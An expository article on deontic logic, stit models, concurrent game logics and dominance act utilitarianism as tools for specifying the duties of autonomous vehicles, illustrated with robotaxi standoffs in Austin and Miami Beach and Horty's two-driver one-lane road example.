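# Deontic logic for the ethical coordination of autonomous vehicles and aircraft

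## Obligation, permission and prohibition, and why vehicles need a logic for them

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to work out what follows from statements about what people ought to do, and it has since been used in contract law and software. Over the past two decades, some researchers have applied it to robots, including self-driving cars. Its hardest use on the road is stating what several vehicles ought to do, individually and together, when they all move at the same time and none controls the others.

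A minor incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates the problem. On October 25, 2026, according to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street*, a driverless Waymo taxi went round a stopped Tesla Cybercab and met a taxi from a third company, Zoox. A Chinese-language report, World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?"), adds that the street was narrow, with parked cars along both sides. The Cybercab faced the same way as the Waymo but was stuck behind a parked vehicle. The Waymo had taken the only clear path down the middle when the Zoox arrived from the other end. The Zoox backed up a little at a time until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept moving towards it, although by then it had space to pass. The video ends before the jam clears.

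This will probably happen more often. Companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that the cars now meet other companies' robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, and Waymo added 771 to its Texas fleet in six months. Cars from the same company can also block each other. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that sat motionless at a junction, both apparently waiting to turn, while traffic built up behind one of them, until one of the two cars eventually turned right.

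These short clips don't show why the cars moved as they did. One commenter on the Austin video guessed that the Waymo's software had misidentified the front of the Zoox as its back and was following it like any car ahead. If so, the fault lay in perception, and a logic of duties would not have fixed it. But even with perfect perception, the cars would still need a way to determine whether the Zoox ought to reverse, whether the Waymo may move forward while it does, and what the Cybercab is required to do if the three together ought to clear the street.

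Deontic logic can answer these questions only if someone supplies the rules, or the values from which rules follow. Given those, it determines exactly what each "ought" and "may" means, what the rules imply in a particular situation, and whether they contradict one another.

*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) distinguishes these rules, called norms, from a system's mission. A car's mission might be to drive a passenger from one city to another, while a norm such as stopping at stop signs constrains how it does so. Much of what follows depends on the fact that a system can violate a norm. A car that tries to obey a stop sign will still run it if the brakes don't work or if stopping would plainly be unsafe.

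### Three notions from one

Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement that can be true or false, such as "the Waymo moves forward". One basic notion is enough, because negation (¬, "not") yields the other two:

- Prohibition: F p = O ¬p. It is forbidden that p when it is obligatory that not p.
- Permission: P p = ¬O ¬p. It is permissible that p when it is not obligatory that not p.

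We can equally start from permission and define O p as ¬P ¬p, so p is obligatory when omitting it is not permitted. When P p and P ¬p both hold, p is optional. If going is optional, the Waymo may go or wait without breaking a rule.

Permission in this sense is only the absence of a duty to the contrary, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, call weak or negative permission. If a rulebook doesn't mention reversing down a street, reversing is weakly permitted, even if no authority ever considered the question. A weak permission for the Waymo to move forward also puts no duty on the Zoox to make room, so two cars can each have permission to enter the same gap.

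### Standard deontic logic

The definitions connect the three notions but do not determine when any of them is true. Standard deontic logic, the usual way to determine this, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In the version presented in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017), a model has a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to its ideal alternatives, and a record of which basic statements are true in which worlds. Every world must have at least one ideal alternative. O p is true at a world when p is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives. It follows that P p is true when p is true in at least one of them, and F p is true when p is true in none.

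Suppose the jam on the Austin street involves only the Zoox and the Waymo, and that it has two ideal alternatives, one in which the Zoox gives way and the Waymo goes through, and one in which they swap roles. "The Zoox or the Waymo gives way" is true in both alternatives, so it is obligatory. "The Zoox gives way" is true in only one, so it is permissible but not obligatory, and the same goes for "The Waymo gives way". It is therefore obligatory that one of them yield, but neither vehicle in particular has a duty to do so.

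The system adds two axioms and a rule of inference to ordinary logic. Axiom K is O(p → q) → (O p → O q), where the arrow means "if … then". Suppose it ought to be that if the Zoox reverses, the Waymo waits, and it also ought to be that the Zoox reverses. In every ideal world, the conditional is true and the Zoox reverses, so the Waymo waits. It therefore ought to be that the Waymo waits. Axiom D is O p → P p, which means that whatever is obligatory is permissible, or equivalently that O p and O ¬p are never true together. This follows because every world must have at least one ideal alternative, and no world can contain both p and not p. Axiom D is a strong assumption about real rulebooks, which sometimes order a driver both to go and to stay. Under the rule of inference, anything provable by logic alone is obligatory.

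This small system already produces results that sound wrong. The best known is Ross's paradox, in which you ought to mail a letter. It is a truth of logic that if you mail the letter, you mail it or burn it, so the rule of inference makes that conditional obligatory. Axiom K then implies that you ought to mail the letter or burn it. By the same steps, a car that ought to stop ought to stop or speed up.

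Pigozzi and van der Torre report that most logicians attribute the paradox to the way "or" works in ordinary language, and the possible-worlds reading supports this view. In English, "you ought to mail it or burn it" suggests that you may choose either, but the logical formula doesn't imply that. If the letter is mailed unburnt in every ideal world, then "mail or burn" is obligatory while burning remains forbidden. Somebody who burns the letter satisfies the derived duty but breaks the original one. The paradox is therefore harmless as long as the original duty is kept alongside the derived one. A program that stored only the derived duty could be dangerous, because it would mark that duty as fulfilled once the car sped up.

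Standard deontic logic also has deeper problems. It sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal, with no degrees between, and it has trouble with duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, as in Chisholm's paradox. The worst gap for traffic, as the Austin example shows, is that the formulas express what ought to be the case but don't represent the cars that could bring it about.

### Why the logic of machine specifications is not enough

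Engineers can already build norms into a vehicle by training it on examples of lawful driving, or by adding penalties for bad behaviour to the formula that its controller minimises. Shea-Blymyer objects that training provides no direct way to enforce a norm and no clear way to reason about how norms interact. Penalties are easier to impose but have many of the same problems. If someone halves the weight of a penalty, for example, it is hard to put into words what duties the new formula gives the car.

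Writing the norms down as logical specifications avoids this, and a logic for machine specifications already exists. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single line of moments running into the future. The formula □p means that p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p holds now or at some later one. "The car never collides" becomes □¬collision. It would be convenient to write duties in the same notation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain why that fails with four statements about one lane change:

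- The car *will* change lanes. This concerns only what happens. The car might get there by sliding on a slippery patch.
- The car *can* change lanes. It has the ability, and may never use it.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. The lane change is the car's own doing.
- The car *ought to* change lanes. It may fail to, whether by choice or because the lane change is impossible.

No two of these are equivalent. A car that sees to its lane change does change lanes, but a car can also change lanes by skidding. LTL can express "will" as ◇change-lane. A temporal logic with branching futures can also express that a lane change happens in some possible future, but not whether the car would bring it about or just skid on ice. No formula built only from what happens or could happen can express "ought".

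The temporal operator □ cannot be used to express obligation. In temporal logic, □p means that p holds now and always, so □p → p is a law. If □p meant "p is obligatory", the law would become "if p is obligatory, then p", and every duty would automatically be fulfilled. Shea-Blymyer makes the same point with a stop sign. If "the car should stop" means that the car stops in every accessible world, then nobody can break the rule by driving on.

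Standard deontic logic escapes because the actual world need not be one of its own ideal alternatives, so O p can be true while p is false. (Shea-Blymyer's survey classes the system as S5, a stronger logic that does contain the step from □p to p. That looks like a slip, given the survey's own stop sign; Pigozzi and van der Torre's label, KD, after the two axioms, is the right one.)

The shortcut also fails after a violation. With the box read as duty, "p is obligatory and p is false" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything. If a car ran a stop sign, it would follow that the car ought to brake, that it ought to accelerate, and that it ought to steer into a wall, so the specification would be useless when the car most needs guidance.

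The logic of necessity can also represent violations if we add one basic statement s, meaning "something has gone wrong that merits a sanction", and define O p as □(¬p → s), which says that necessarily, if p fails, then s. The philosopher Alan Anderson proposed this in the 1950s. If we also assume that it is possible to avoid the sanction, the result is equivalent to standard deontic logic, so the case for a separate deontic notation cannot rest on violation alone. But like standard deontic logic, this reduction does not represent agents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want necessity, ability, agency and obligation as distinct operators with their own rules, so that a designer need not invent a new basic statement for each new situation. I think agency is the decisive one for vehicles that must act together.

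### Where in the vehicle the reasoning takes place

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume what they describe as the standard two-layer architecture for autonomous vehicles. A logical planner picks the next manoeuvre, such as "change lanes" or "turn right", and a motion planner below it turns the manoeuvre into movement, controlling details such as the angle of the wheels. Deontic formulas apply to the logical planner, not the motion planner. In Austin, the logical planner's options would have been something like hold, reverse, or pull round the Zoox, and the formulas would classify these as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

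Separating the planner from the layer that carries out its decisions keeps the reasoning manageable and lets conclusions about duty hold regardless of the equations that govern a particular car. But even when the planner chooses a manoeuvre that is permissible in every respect, the lower layer may scrape a parked car while carrying it out. And a vehicle that uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering has no separate logical planner to attach the formulas to, so the logic could serve only as an external check.

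### From von Wright to provably permissible robots

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic as a formal system in 1951, using the logic of necessity and possibility as a guide. Standard deontic logic grew out of that work. The philosopher John Horty later developed a logic of what an agent ought to do, built on stit ("sees to it that") models, which represent an agent's choices among possible futures. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, applied Horty's logic to machines. They encoded its rules of inference in Athena, a computer system for constructing and checking proofs, and suggested that mechanically checked proofs could establish that a robot's actions were permissible or obligatory. Translating the proof into English would give the reasons. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work on self-driving cars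 also starts from Horty's logic.

A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) described the method more fully. Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which can come from any school or mix several. For example, it might be utilitarian about painkiller doses and deontological (based on duties, whatever the outcome) about mercy killing. Logicians then translate the code into formulas and add others for general facts about time and action and for the particular place, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot may take a meaningful action only if a proof from all these formulas shows that the action is at least permissible. It must also do whatever is obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. If the logic cannot settle a case by itself, a human takes over with an interactive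 proof system.

Bringsjord and colleagues mainly argue that proof deserves more trust than testing, because a robot that passes every test may still fail in the next case, while the conclusion of a proof is certain to follow from its premises. But the premises must also be true. In the intensive care unit they use as their example, the floor plan doesn't change, but the facts that matter in a narrow street include what the other cars are doing at that instant, which no overseer can write down beforehand. There is also no time to consult a human in the middle of a manoeuvre. A car that finds no proof in time for any of its options still affects traffic by standing where it is, which is how two Waymos came to hold up traffic in Miami Beach.

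## How logic represents agents that choose at the same moment

A designer can list what each car in a narrow street could do and work out where every combination leads, even though nobody can know in advance what the other cars will do. Stit logic, which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began to develop in the 1980s, does this with a tree of possible futures. Computer scientists came to the same problem through games and automata. All these models describe only what agents do and can do, and logicians add obligations afterwards.

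### The tree, the histories and the choices

The tree consists of moments, ordered by "earlier than". It can branch towards the future but never towards the past, so if two moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. A history is one complete branch of the tree. Many histories can pass through the same moment m, and H_m is the set of them. For example, the car ahead may brake one second after m on some of these histories but not on others.

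A statement about the future is therefore true or false only relative to a moment m and a history h, written m/h. "The cars will collide" may be true at m/h and false at m/h′, even though h and h′ are identical up to m. A statement that is true on every history through m is settled true at m.

An agent acts by ruling out some of these histories. Agent α's choice at m is a partition of H_m, which divides the histories into groups so that each history belongs to exactly one group. Each group is an action available to α. Braking, for instance, is the set of all histories that remain possible if α brakes. α picks the group, but which history in it occurs depends on the other agents and on things like the state of the road.

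Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* puts two conditions on these partitions. The first is that two histories that stay together for a while after m must belong to the same action at m. A car 200 metres from a junction can't yet choose between turning left and turning right there, because the histories haven't separated. The second condition, the independence of agents, requires every combination of actions, one for each agent, to have at least one history in common. For two agents, this means that K_α ∩ K_β ≠ ∅ for every action K_α of α and every action K_β of β. So no agent can remove another's option at the same moment, though it can remove options the other would have had later.

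### Seeing to it that something happens

The cstit operator, whose "c" stands for the logician Brian Chellas, is the simpler of the two agency operators. The formula [α cstit: A] means that α's action guarantees A whatever else happens. It is true at m/h when A is true on every history in the action that α performs on h.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, illustrate this with a moment that has six histories. Action K₁ leaves h₁ to h₄ open, and K₂ leaves h₅ and h₆ open. A is true on every history except h₄. Suppose K₁ is "keep the speed", K₂ is "slow down" and A is "the car gets round the bend without skidding". On h₅ the car sees to it that A, because A is true on both histories in K₂. A is also true on h₁, but there the car doesn't see to it that A, because K₁ could have led to h₄, where A is false.

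The definition of cstit oddly implies that every agent sees to it that an inevitable outcome happens. Suppose a lorry is sliding on ice and will hit a parked van whatever anyone does. "The lorry hits the van" is then true on every history, so every action of every agent guarantees it, and even a taxi three streets away sees to it that the lorry hits the van.

The deliberative operator, dstit, rules this out by requiring that the result could have failed. The formula [α dstit: A] is true at m/h when [α cstit: A] is true there and A is false on at least one history through m. The lecture notes *Session 9* explain that if A could not have failed, circumstances had already made it necessary and the agent had no real choice. With dstit, neither the taxi nor the lorry sees to the crash at that moment. The lorry driver may still have seen to it earlier, by taking the hill too fast.

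The logic of dstit is less regular than that of cstit. If α's action guarantees A, and A implies B, then the action also guarantees B, so cstit carries over to all logical consequences. This fails for dstit, because B may be inevitable. For example, a car that deliberately stops doesn't deliberately see to it that it either stops or doesn't. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the "ought" they take from John Horty uses cstit for this reason, but they put dstit inside it where they need to express that a car had an alternative.

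One such use is refraining. An agent α refrains from A when it sees to it, in the dstit sense, that it does not see to A. This means that α's present action doesn't deliberately guarantee A, but some other action open to α would have. A car that stays put refrains from moving if it could have moved off, but not if its battery is dead.

### Two drivers on a one-lane road

The standard example of simultaneous choice comes from Horty, and Pigozzi and van der Torre reproduce it along with its model. Two drivers, α and β, are driving towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each must either swerve or continue. There is only one direction to swerve, so if both swerve they still collide. They avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves.

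| History | Driver α | Driver β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | swerves | continues | no collision |
| h₂ | swerves | swerves | collision |
| h₃ | continues | swerves | no collision |
| h₄ | continues | continues | collision |

For driver α, swerving is the set of histories {h₁, h₂} and continuing is {h₃, h₄}. For driver β, swerving is {h₂, h₃} and continuing is {h₁, h₄}. Each action of α shares exactly one history with each action of β, so the model satisfies independence.

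When α swerves, α guarantees little of interest beyond the swerve itself. Swerving and continuing each contain a history with a collision and one without, so neither driver alone can guarantee safety or a crash. The two pass each other exactly when one swerves and the other continues, so α's choice determines which of β's actions would be safe.

The two drivers can guarantee more together than either can alone. A group's joint action consists of the histories that its members' actions have in common, and here each combination of actions leaves a single history. On h₁, α and β together see to it that there is no collision, although neither does so individually. On h₄, they together see to it that they crash. Neither driver refrains from preventing that crash, because neither had an action that would have guaranteed avoiding it. What either driver ought to do also depends on how good each history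 is.

Independence also means that one driver, α, cannot deliberately see to it that another, β, deliberately sees to anything. Suppose α could, and let A be what β sees to. Then on every history in α's action, β's action would guarantee A. By independence, α's action shares a history with each of β's actions, so every one of β's actions would guarantee A. But then A could not have failed, and β could not have deliberately seen to it. α can still put pressure on β over time. If α edges forward, β may have fewer options a second later, but β still chooses among them.

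### Games in which every player moves at once

Concurrent game structures replace the tree with a set of states. In each state, every agent chooses one of its available actions at the same time as the others, and these choices form a joint move that determines the next state. The one-lane road needs only a starting state and two outcomes, "passed" and "collided", each reached by two of the four joint moves.

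Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to describe such structures. Its main formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, is true in a state when the coalition C (any set of agents) has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy covers later moves as well as the present one, so φ can describe a long manoeuvre. For the jam in Austin, ⟨⟨Waymo, Zoox⟩⟩◇clear means that the two taxis can together ensure that the street eventually clears, whatever the Cybercab does.

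X means "in the next state". On the one-lane road, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩X¬collision and ⟨⟨β⟩⟩X¬collision are both false, while ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩X¬collision is true. The last formula requires only that a safe joint move exists. There are two such moves, and the drivers can't agree on one. If each continues, expecting the other to swerve, they crash even though each has done their part in a safe joint move.

ATL therefore expresses what agents can do. Its formulas are true or false at states, before anyone has moved, so it can't directly express that α is now seeing to it that α swerves. In stit logic, a formula is true or false on a particular history, which includes what α chooses. Broersen's *CTL.STIT* combines CTL, a branching-time logic, with a strategic form of stit. The combined logic includes all of ATL, and Broersen argues that its extra expressive power is important for reasoning about norms, among other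 things.

The two kinds of model also treat chance differently. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, identify three assumptions behind concurrent game models and argue that all of them are too strong:

- Every coalition always has some joint action available (seriality).
- Any available joint actions of two separate coalitions can be combined (independence of agents).
- A joint move of all the agents has exactly one outcome (determinism).

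On a wet road, the same press on the brakes can end in a stop or a skid, which violates determinism. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) describes the common remedy of adding nature as another player whose "move" selects the outcome. Stit models don't need this player, since several histories can remain possible after every agent has acted. Seriality is easy to secure if doing nothing counts as an action, as it should on the road, where a stationary car can block a junction.

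### Machines that run in step

Engineers usually start by modeling each machine separately as a transition system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the textbook definition, in which a transition system has states, actions that lead from one state to another, and labels for the basic statements that are true in each state. To model several machines together, engineers combine their transition systems into a product, where each state combines one state from each machine. The rule for combining the systems determines whether the machines act at the same moment.

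One such rule is handshaking, in which components perform shared actions together and otherwise move separately. This suits systems with a controller. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (2025) has an example with two trains and a tunnel. Each train can be waiting, in the tunnel, or out of it, and a controller synchronises with both trains so that they are never in the tunnel together. But the trains don't have to move at the same time, so the example doesn't capture two drivers who must each choose before seeing what the other does.

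*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) uses a synchronous product, in which both automata move on the same set of actions or neither moves. A relaxed version lets one automaton move alone when the other has no matching transition. The paper represents the two agents as Moore machines, which are automata whose output depends only on their current state. At every step, both machines emit their actions, read each other's and change state. Like the drivers on the one-lane road, neither machine can adjust its action to what the other is doing in the same step.

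Automata can also generate stit models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model each vehicle as a stit automaton, with numerical weights on its transitions, and traffic as the product of these automata. Running the product generates the tree, in which each transition adds a moment and each endless run is a history. A car that can wait or drive at every step needs only two states, yet its tree has infinitely many histories.

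A designer can build this model from parts instead of drawing the whole tree by hand. If a Zoox replaces one of the Waymos, only one automaton changes. Combining the weights is harder. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the method to each application, and in traffic the designer has to decide how a delay to one company's passenger compares with a delay to another's.

### Adding obligations

As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out, ATL has no obligation operator. Broersen's *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* defines obligations in terms of ATL formulas, much as Alan Anderson had defined them in terms of necessity. Broersen had already worked on duties with deadlines in CTL, which describes what happens on possible paths. ATL makes it possible to connect such duties with what agents can bring about, including through the principle that "ought" implies "can". Broersen also argues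 that a duty to achieve something generally needs a deadline. Without one, a taxi with a duty to clear a junction breaks no rule, however long it stays there.

Deontic interpreted systems, which Franco Raimondi and Alessio Lomuscio showed how to check by computer in 2004, attach norms to states. The designer sorts each agent's local states into permitted and forbidden ones. It is obligatory for an agent that p when p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that agent's local state is permitted. This works well for describing a machine that functions correctly, such as a taxi whose doors stay shut while it moves, but less well for the two drivers. If the designer classifies "crashed" as a forbidden local state for α, it is obligatory for α that there is no collision, although α has no action that guarantees this.

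Designers can instead attach norms to transitions. A normative system is then a list of forbidden transitions, and something is obligatory if it holds on every path that avoids them. The designer should mark the forbidden transitions but keep them in the model. Removing them would make it impossible for any vehicle to break the rules, which is the same mistake as reading □ as "ought".

The effect of a prohibition also depends on whether it applies to joint moves or individual actions. Suppose a designer forbids the two joint moves that end in a collision. Nobody crashes if the drivers comply, but α can't tell whether swerving is lawful, because that depends on what β is doing. If the designer instead forbids α to continue and β to swerve, each driver can comply whatever the other does, and if both comply, the result is h₁. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which driver gets which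 rule, and the model provides no reason to prefer h₁ to h₃.

Kharraz and colleagues build the interaction into the norms themselves. They record what each of two parties attempts at each step, and an action succeeds only if both parties enable it. Their three basic norms for a party p and an action a are:

- Obligation: both parties must enable a.
- Prohibition: at least one of them must not enable a.
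- Permission: if p attempts a, the other party must enable it too.

Permission here is much stronger than the weak permission of standard deontic logic. If the Waymo has this stronger permission and tries to pass, the Zoox must let it.

In an example from Kharraz and colleagues, two robots on a factory floor have to lift packages together. If a lift fails, the contract allows one more try. In one run, a robot detects a package and attempts the lift twice while its partner does nothing, and the second failure violates the contract. Kharraz and colleagues need the record of attempts to assign blame, because a list of successful actions would show no lift in either step and would not distinguish the robot that tried from the one that didn't.

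### Vehicles that block each other

The independence condition looks doubtful for solid objects that compete for the same space. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) lists several researchers who have dropped it. The computer scientist Marek Sergot argued that neither independence nor determinism commonly holds, and Royakkers and Hughes used models without either. Their reason is that what one agent can do often depends on what others are doing at the same time.

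Independence applies only to the options that agents have at the same moment, and it permits earlier actions to reduce those options. Much of the blocking in traffic happens over time, so it is compatible with independence. When the Zoox in Austin backed up against a parked car, for example, reversing further was no longer one of its options.

A harder case is a one-lane road with a lay-by that holds one car. Each driver has two options, to enter the lay-by or to stay on the road. Independence fails because there is no history in which both cars enter the lay-by. Three histories remain: α enters, β enters, or both stay on the road and crash.

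If the model is left like this, the action "α enters" contains a single history, in which β stays on the road and nobody is hurt, so entering the lay-by guarantees α's safety. The same is true of β. Each driver appears to have a sure way to avoid the crash, but only because the model dangerously omits the case in which both steer for the lay-by and collide at its entrance. It also follows that α, by entering, deliberately sees to it that β deliberately stays on the road, even though α does not control β's car.

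The remedy is to describe the options as attempts. *Completeness of coalition logics* credits Sergot with observing that independence holds if actions are restricted to attempts. The drivers can then choose any combination of "steer for the lay-by" and "keep straight". If both steer for the lay-by, they may collide, or one may get in while the other stops short, and the model needs a history for each outcome. The model then correctly shows that steering for the lay-by does not guarantee safety.

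For cars that nobody coordinates, it is therefore safer to keep the independence assumption and list attempts. Li and Ju's more general models, which drop all three assumptions, fit better where equipment excludes a combination, as the controller does for the two trains. If one car brakes automatically whenever the other pulls out, a model that puts both events at the same moment violates independence. The designer should split that moment into two, with the braking second.

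Independence affects how engineers write down the options of a logical planner, the layer of the vehicle's software to which deontic formulas apply. The planner's manoeuvres have names like "change lanes" and "pull round the Zoox", which describe successful outcomes. Two cars that try to move into the same gap can't both succeed. Under independence, at most one of them can have an action that guarantees it the gap, because if both did, there would be a history on which both cars got it. A rule that requires a car to *be* in a gap may therefore require something the car can't ensure, but the car can always comply with a rule about when to signal, steer or hold back, as long as its own controls work.

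## What one vehicle ought to do when it cannot know what the others will do

A stit model shows what a car can guarantee, but not what it ought to guarantee. John Horty's logic derives duties from a value function, which assigns every history a number for how good it is. A designer might base the numbers on injuries, delays or both.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Once the histories have values, standard deontic logic carries over easily to the tree. The best histories through a moment replace the ideal worlds, and it ought to be that A when A is true on all of these histories. One could then define an agent's duties the same way, so that α ought to see to it that A exactly when it ought to be that α sees to it that A. Paul McNamara, in his review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, calls this the Meinong–Chisholm reduction.

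In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) rejected the reduction, but first defended it against an older objection from the philosopher Peter Geach. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so the reduction seems to give Ginger a duty to dance whenever Fred has one. Horty replied that the dance is distinct from Fred's seeing to it and from Ginger's seeing to it, and that one of them can see to it without the other doing so. The same holds for two cars that pass each other in a narrow street.

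Horty's own counterexample is the gambling problem. An agent with $5 can gamble it or keep it. If the agent gambles, they end up with $10 in one history and nothing in another. If they don't, they have $5 in every history. Nobody knows the odds. In the best history, which ends with $10, the agent gambles, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. By the reduction, the agent therefore ought to gamble, although nothing in the description favours gambling over keeping the money. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, the reduction ranks single histories, but an agent can only choose an action, which is usually a set of several histories.

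A car behind a slow lorry just before a blind bend could face the gambler's choice. Overtaking is worth 10 if the other lane is clear and 0 if a car is coming, while staying behind the lorry is worth 5 either way. Under the reduction, the car ought to overtake, because in the best history it overtakes and the lane is clear.

McNamara doubts one premise of Horty's argument, that whatever is necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. Under this principle, if it ought to be that the agent wins, and winning requires gambling, then it ought to be that the agent gambles. Ross's paradox relies on the same principle, and someone who rejects the principle could keep the reduction. But the principle follows if "ought to be" is defined as "true on all the best histories", so a designer who uses that definition still derives a duty to overtake at the bend.

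### The dominance obligation

Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, had already proposed ranking actions instead of histories, using an idea from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where the chooser has no probabilities to work with. The resulting logic is Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU). Its central definition has four parts:

- **Comparing sets.** For two sets of histories, X ≤ Y when every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in X.
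- **Background states.** A state S for α is a joint action of all the other agents. If two other cars have two options each, α faces four states.
- **Dominance.** Action K′ weakly dominates action K when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. If K does not also weakly dominate K′, then K′ dominates K.
- **Optimal actions.** An action is optimal when no other action of α dominates it. If α has finitely many actions, at least one is optimal.

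The formula ⊙[α cstit: A], read as "α ought to see to it that A", is true when every optimal action of α guarantees A. Its truth depends on the moment but not on the history, so α's duties at a moment are the same whatever α and the others then do.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) shows why actions are compared state by state. A student must decide whether to study before knowing if a strict or a lenient professor will set the exam. Slacking under the lenient professor may be better than studying under the strict one, so not every history in which the student studies is better than every history in which the student slacks. But studying is better under each professor, so by what is called sure-thing reasoning, the student ought to study.

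For a traffic example, suppose α is about to change lanes and can signal or not, while β, in the next lane, decides at the same moment whether to make room:

| | β makes room | β keeps its place |
|---|---|---|
| α signals | 10 | 5 |
| α doesn't signal | 8 | 3 |

Whatever β does, signalling is worth two more than not signalling, so it dominates, and α ought to signal. This holds even though not signalling when β makes room (8) is better than signalling when β doesn't (5).

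Sure-thing reasoning goes wrong if the agent's action affects which state occurs. In another of Ruhr University Bochum's examples, slacking is worth 6 to a student who passes and 2 to one who fails, while studying is worth 4 and 0. Slacking is better in both cases, but concluding that the student should slack ignores that studying makes a pass more likely. The same reasoning would imply that a car ought to speed, since speeding saves time whether or not there is a crash. DAU blocks this argument because it counts only the other agents' simultaneous choices as background states, and α cannot affect those. Whether there is a crash is not a background state.

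Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also assume that all the cars share one value function, as if they were cooperating towards a common goal. This is plausible for the two drivers on the one-lane road, since neither wants a crash.

Under these definitions, DAU rules out contradictory duties, because no action can guarantee both A and ¬A. "Ought" also implies "can", because α always has at least one optimal action, and that action guarantees whatever α ought to see to. However, because ⊙ is built on cstit, α also has a duty to see to anything inevitable, such as the sliding lorry's crash into the parked van. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) formulates a stricter principle that would exclude such duties by requiring that an agent's obligation be violable.

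### The two drivers

On the one-lane road, where exactly one driver has to swerve, give the histories without a collision the value 1 and the others 0:

| | β swerves | β continues |
|---|---|---|
| α swerves | 0 (h₂) | 1 (h₁) |
| α continues | 1 (h₃) | 0 (h₄) |

Continuing is better for α if β swerves, and swerving is better if β continues. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. One guarantees that α swerves and the other guarantees that α doesn't, so α has no duty to swerve and no duty to continue. By symmetry, the same is true of β.

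It still ought to be that the cars don't collide, since they don't collide on either of the best histories. But α has no duty to see to this, because neither of α's actions guarantees it.

DAU defines permission as the dual of obligation, so P[α cstit: A] means ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. Both swerving and continuing are therefore permissible for α. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the formula as meaning that α can ensure A without violating any obligation, which holds for swerving but not in general. Since α has no duty to ensure that there is no collision, the definition also permits α to ensure one, which α can't do alone. This is weak permission again, so a designer has to check separately whether the car can ensure A.

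DAU can still rule out some behaviour here. Suppose α has a third option, to hesitate in the middle of the road, which leads to a collision whatever β does. Hesitating is worth 0 in both states, so swerving and continuing each dominate it. α therefore ought to see to it that it either swerves or continues, but it has no duty to do one rather than the other. In a similar case from Ruhr University Bochum, two hosts, Rick and Morty, can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. Each ought to invite A or B, but neither has a duty to invite A in particular.

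### Duties that depend on what the other driver does

Horty contrasts DAU with what he calls the orthodox reading, which compares α's actions only in the state that actually occurs. On this reading, α ought to swerve on h₁ and h₄, where β continues, and ought to continue on h₂ and h₃, where β swerves. α always has a definite duty, but the duty depends on the history.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the orthodox "ought" as backward-looking. After a crash on h₄, α might say, "I ought to have swerved." Horty's *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* later combined the two readings in one theory, in which whether an action is right depends on the moment from which we judge it. The dominance verdict is correct when we judge from the moment of choice, and the orthodox verdict is correct when we judge from a later moment.

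The orthodox reading could be useful to an accident investigator, who knows what both cars did. It can't guide a car's planner, because it depends on β's choice, which is unavailable when the planner makes its own. Even in hindsight, following it wouldn't guarantee safety. On h₄ each driver ought to have swerved, but if both had, they would have crashed on h₂ instead.

### Conditional obligation

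A planner can explicitly condition an obligation on what β might do. The formula ⊙([α cstit: A]/X) means that α ought to see to it that A under the condition X. The planner evaluates it by keeping only the actions that have at least one history on which X is true, then comparing them as before, but only on the histories where X is true. The formula is true when every optimal action in this comparison guarantees A.

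Let X be "β continues", which is true on h₁ and h₄. Both of α's actions remain available, since each contains one of these histories. Given X, swerving leads only to h₁, worth 1, and continuing leads only to h₄, worth 0. Swerving dominates, so α ought to swerve given that β continues. α ought to continue given that β swerves.

An action doesn't have to guarantee X to stay in the comparison. If it did, α would have no actions left, because α cannot guarantee that β continues. But under Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definition, an optimal action must guarantee A on all of its histories, including those on which X is false. So given that β continues, α ought to swerve, but it is not true that α ought to see to it that there is no collision, because swerving could still lead to h₂.

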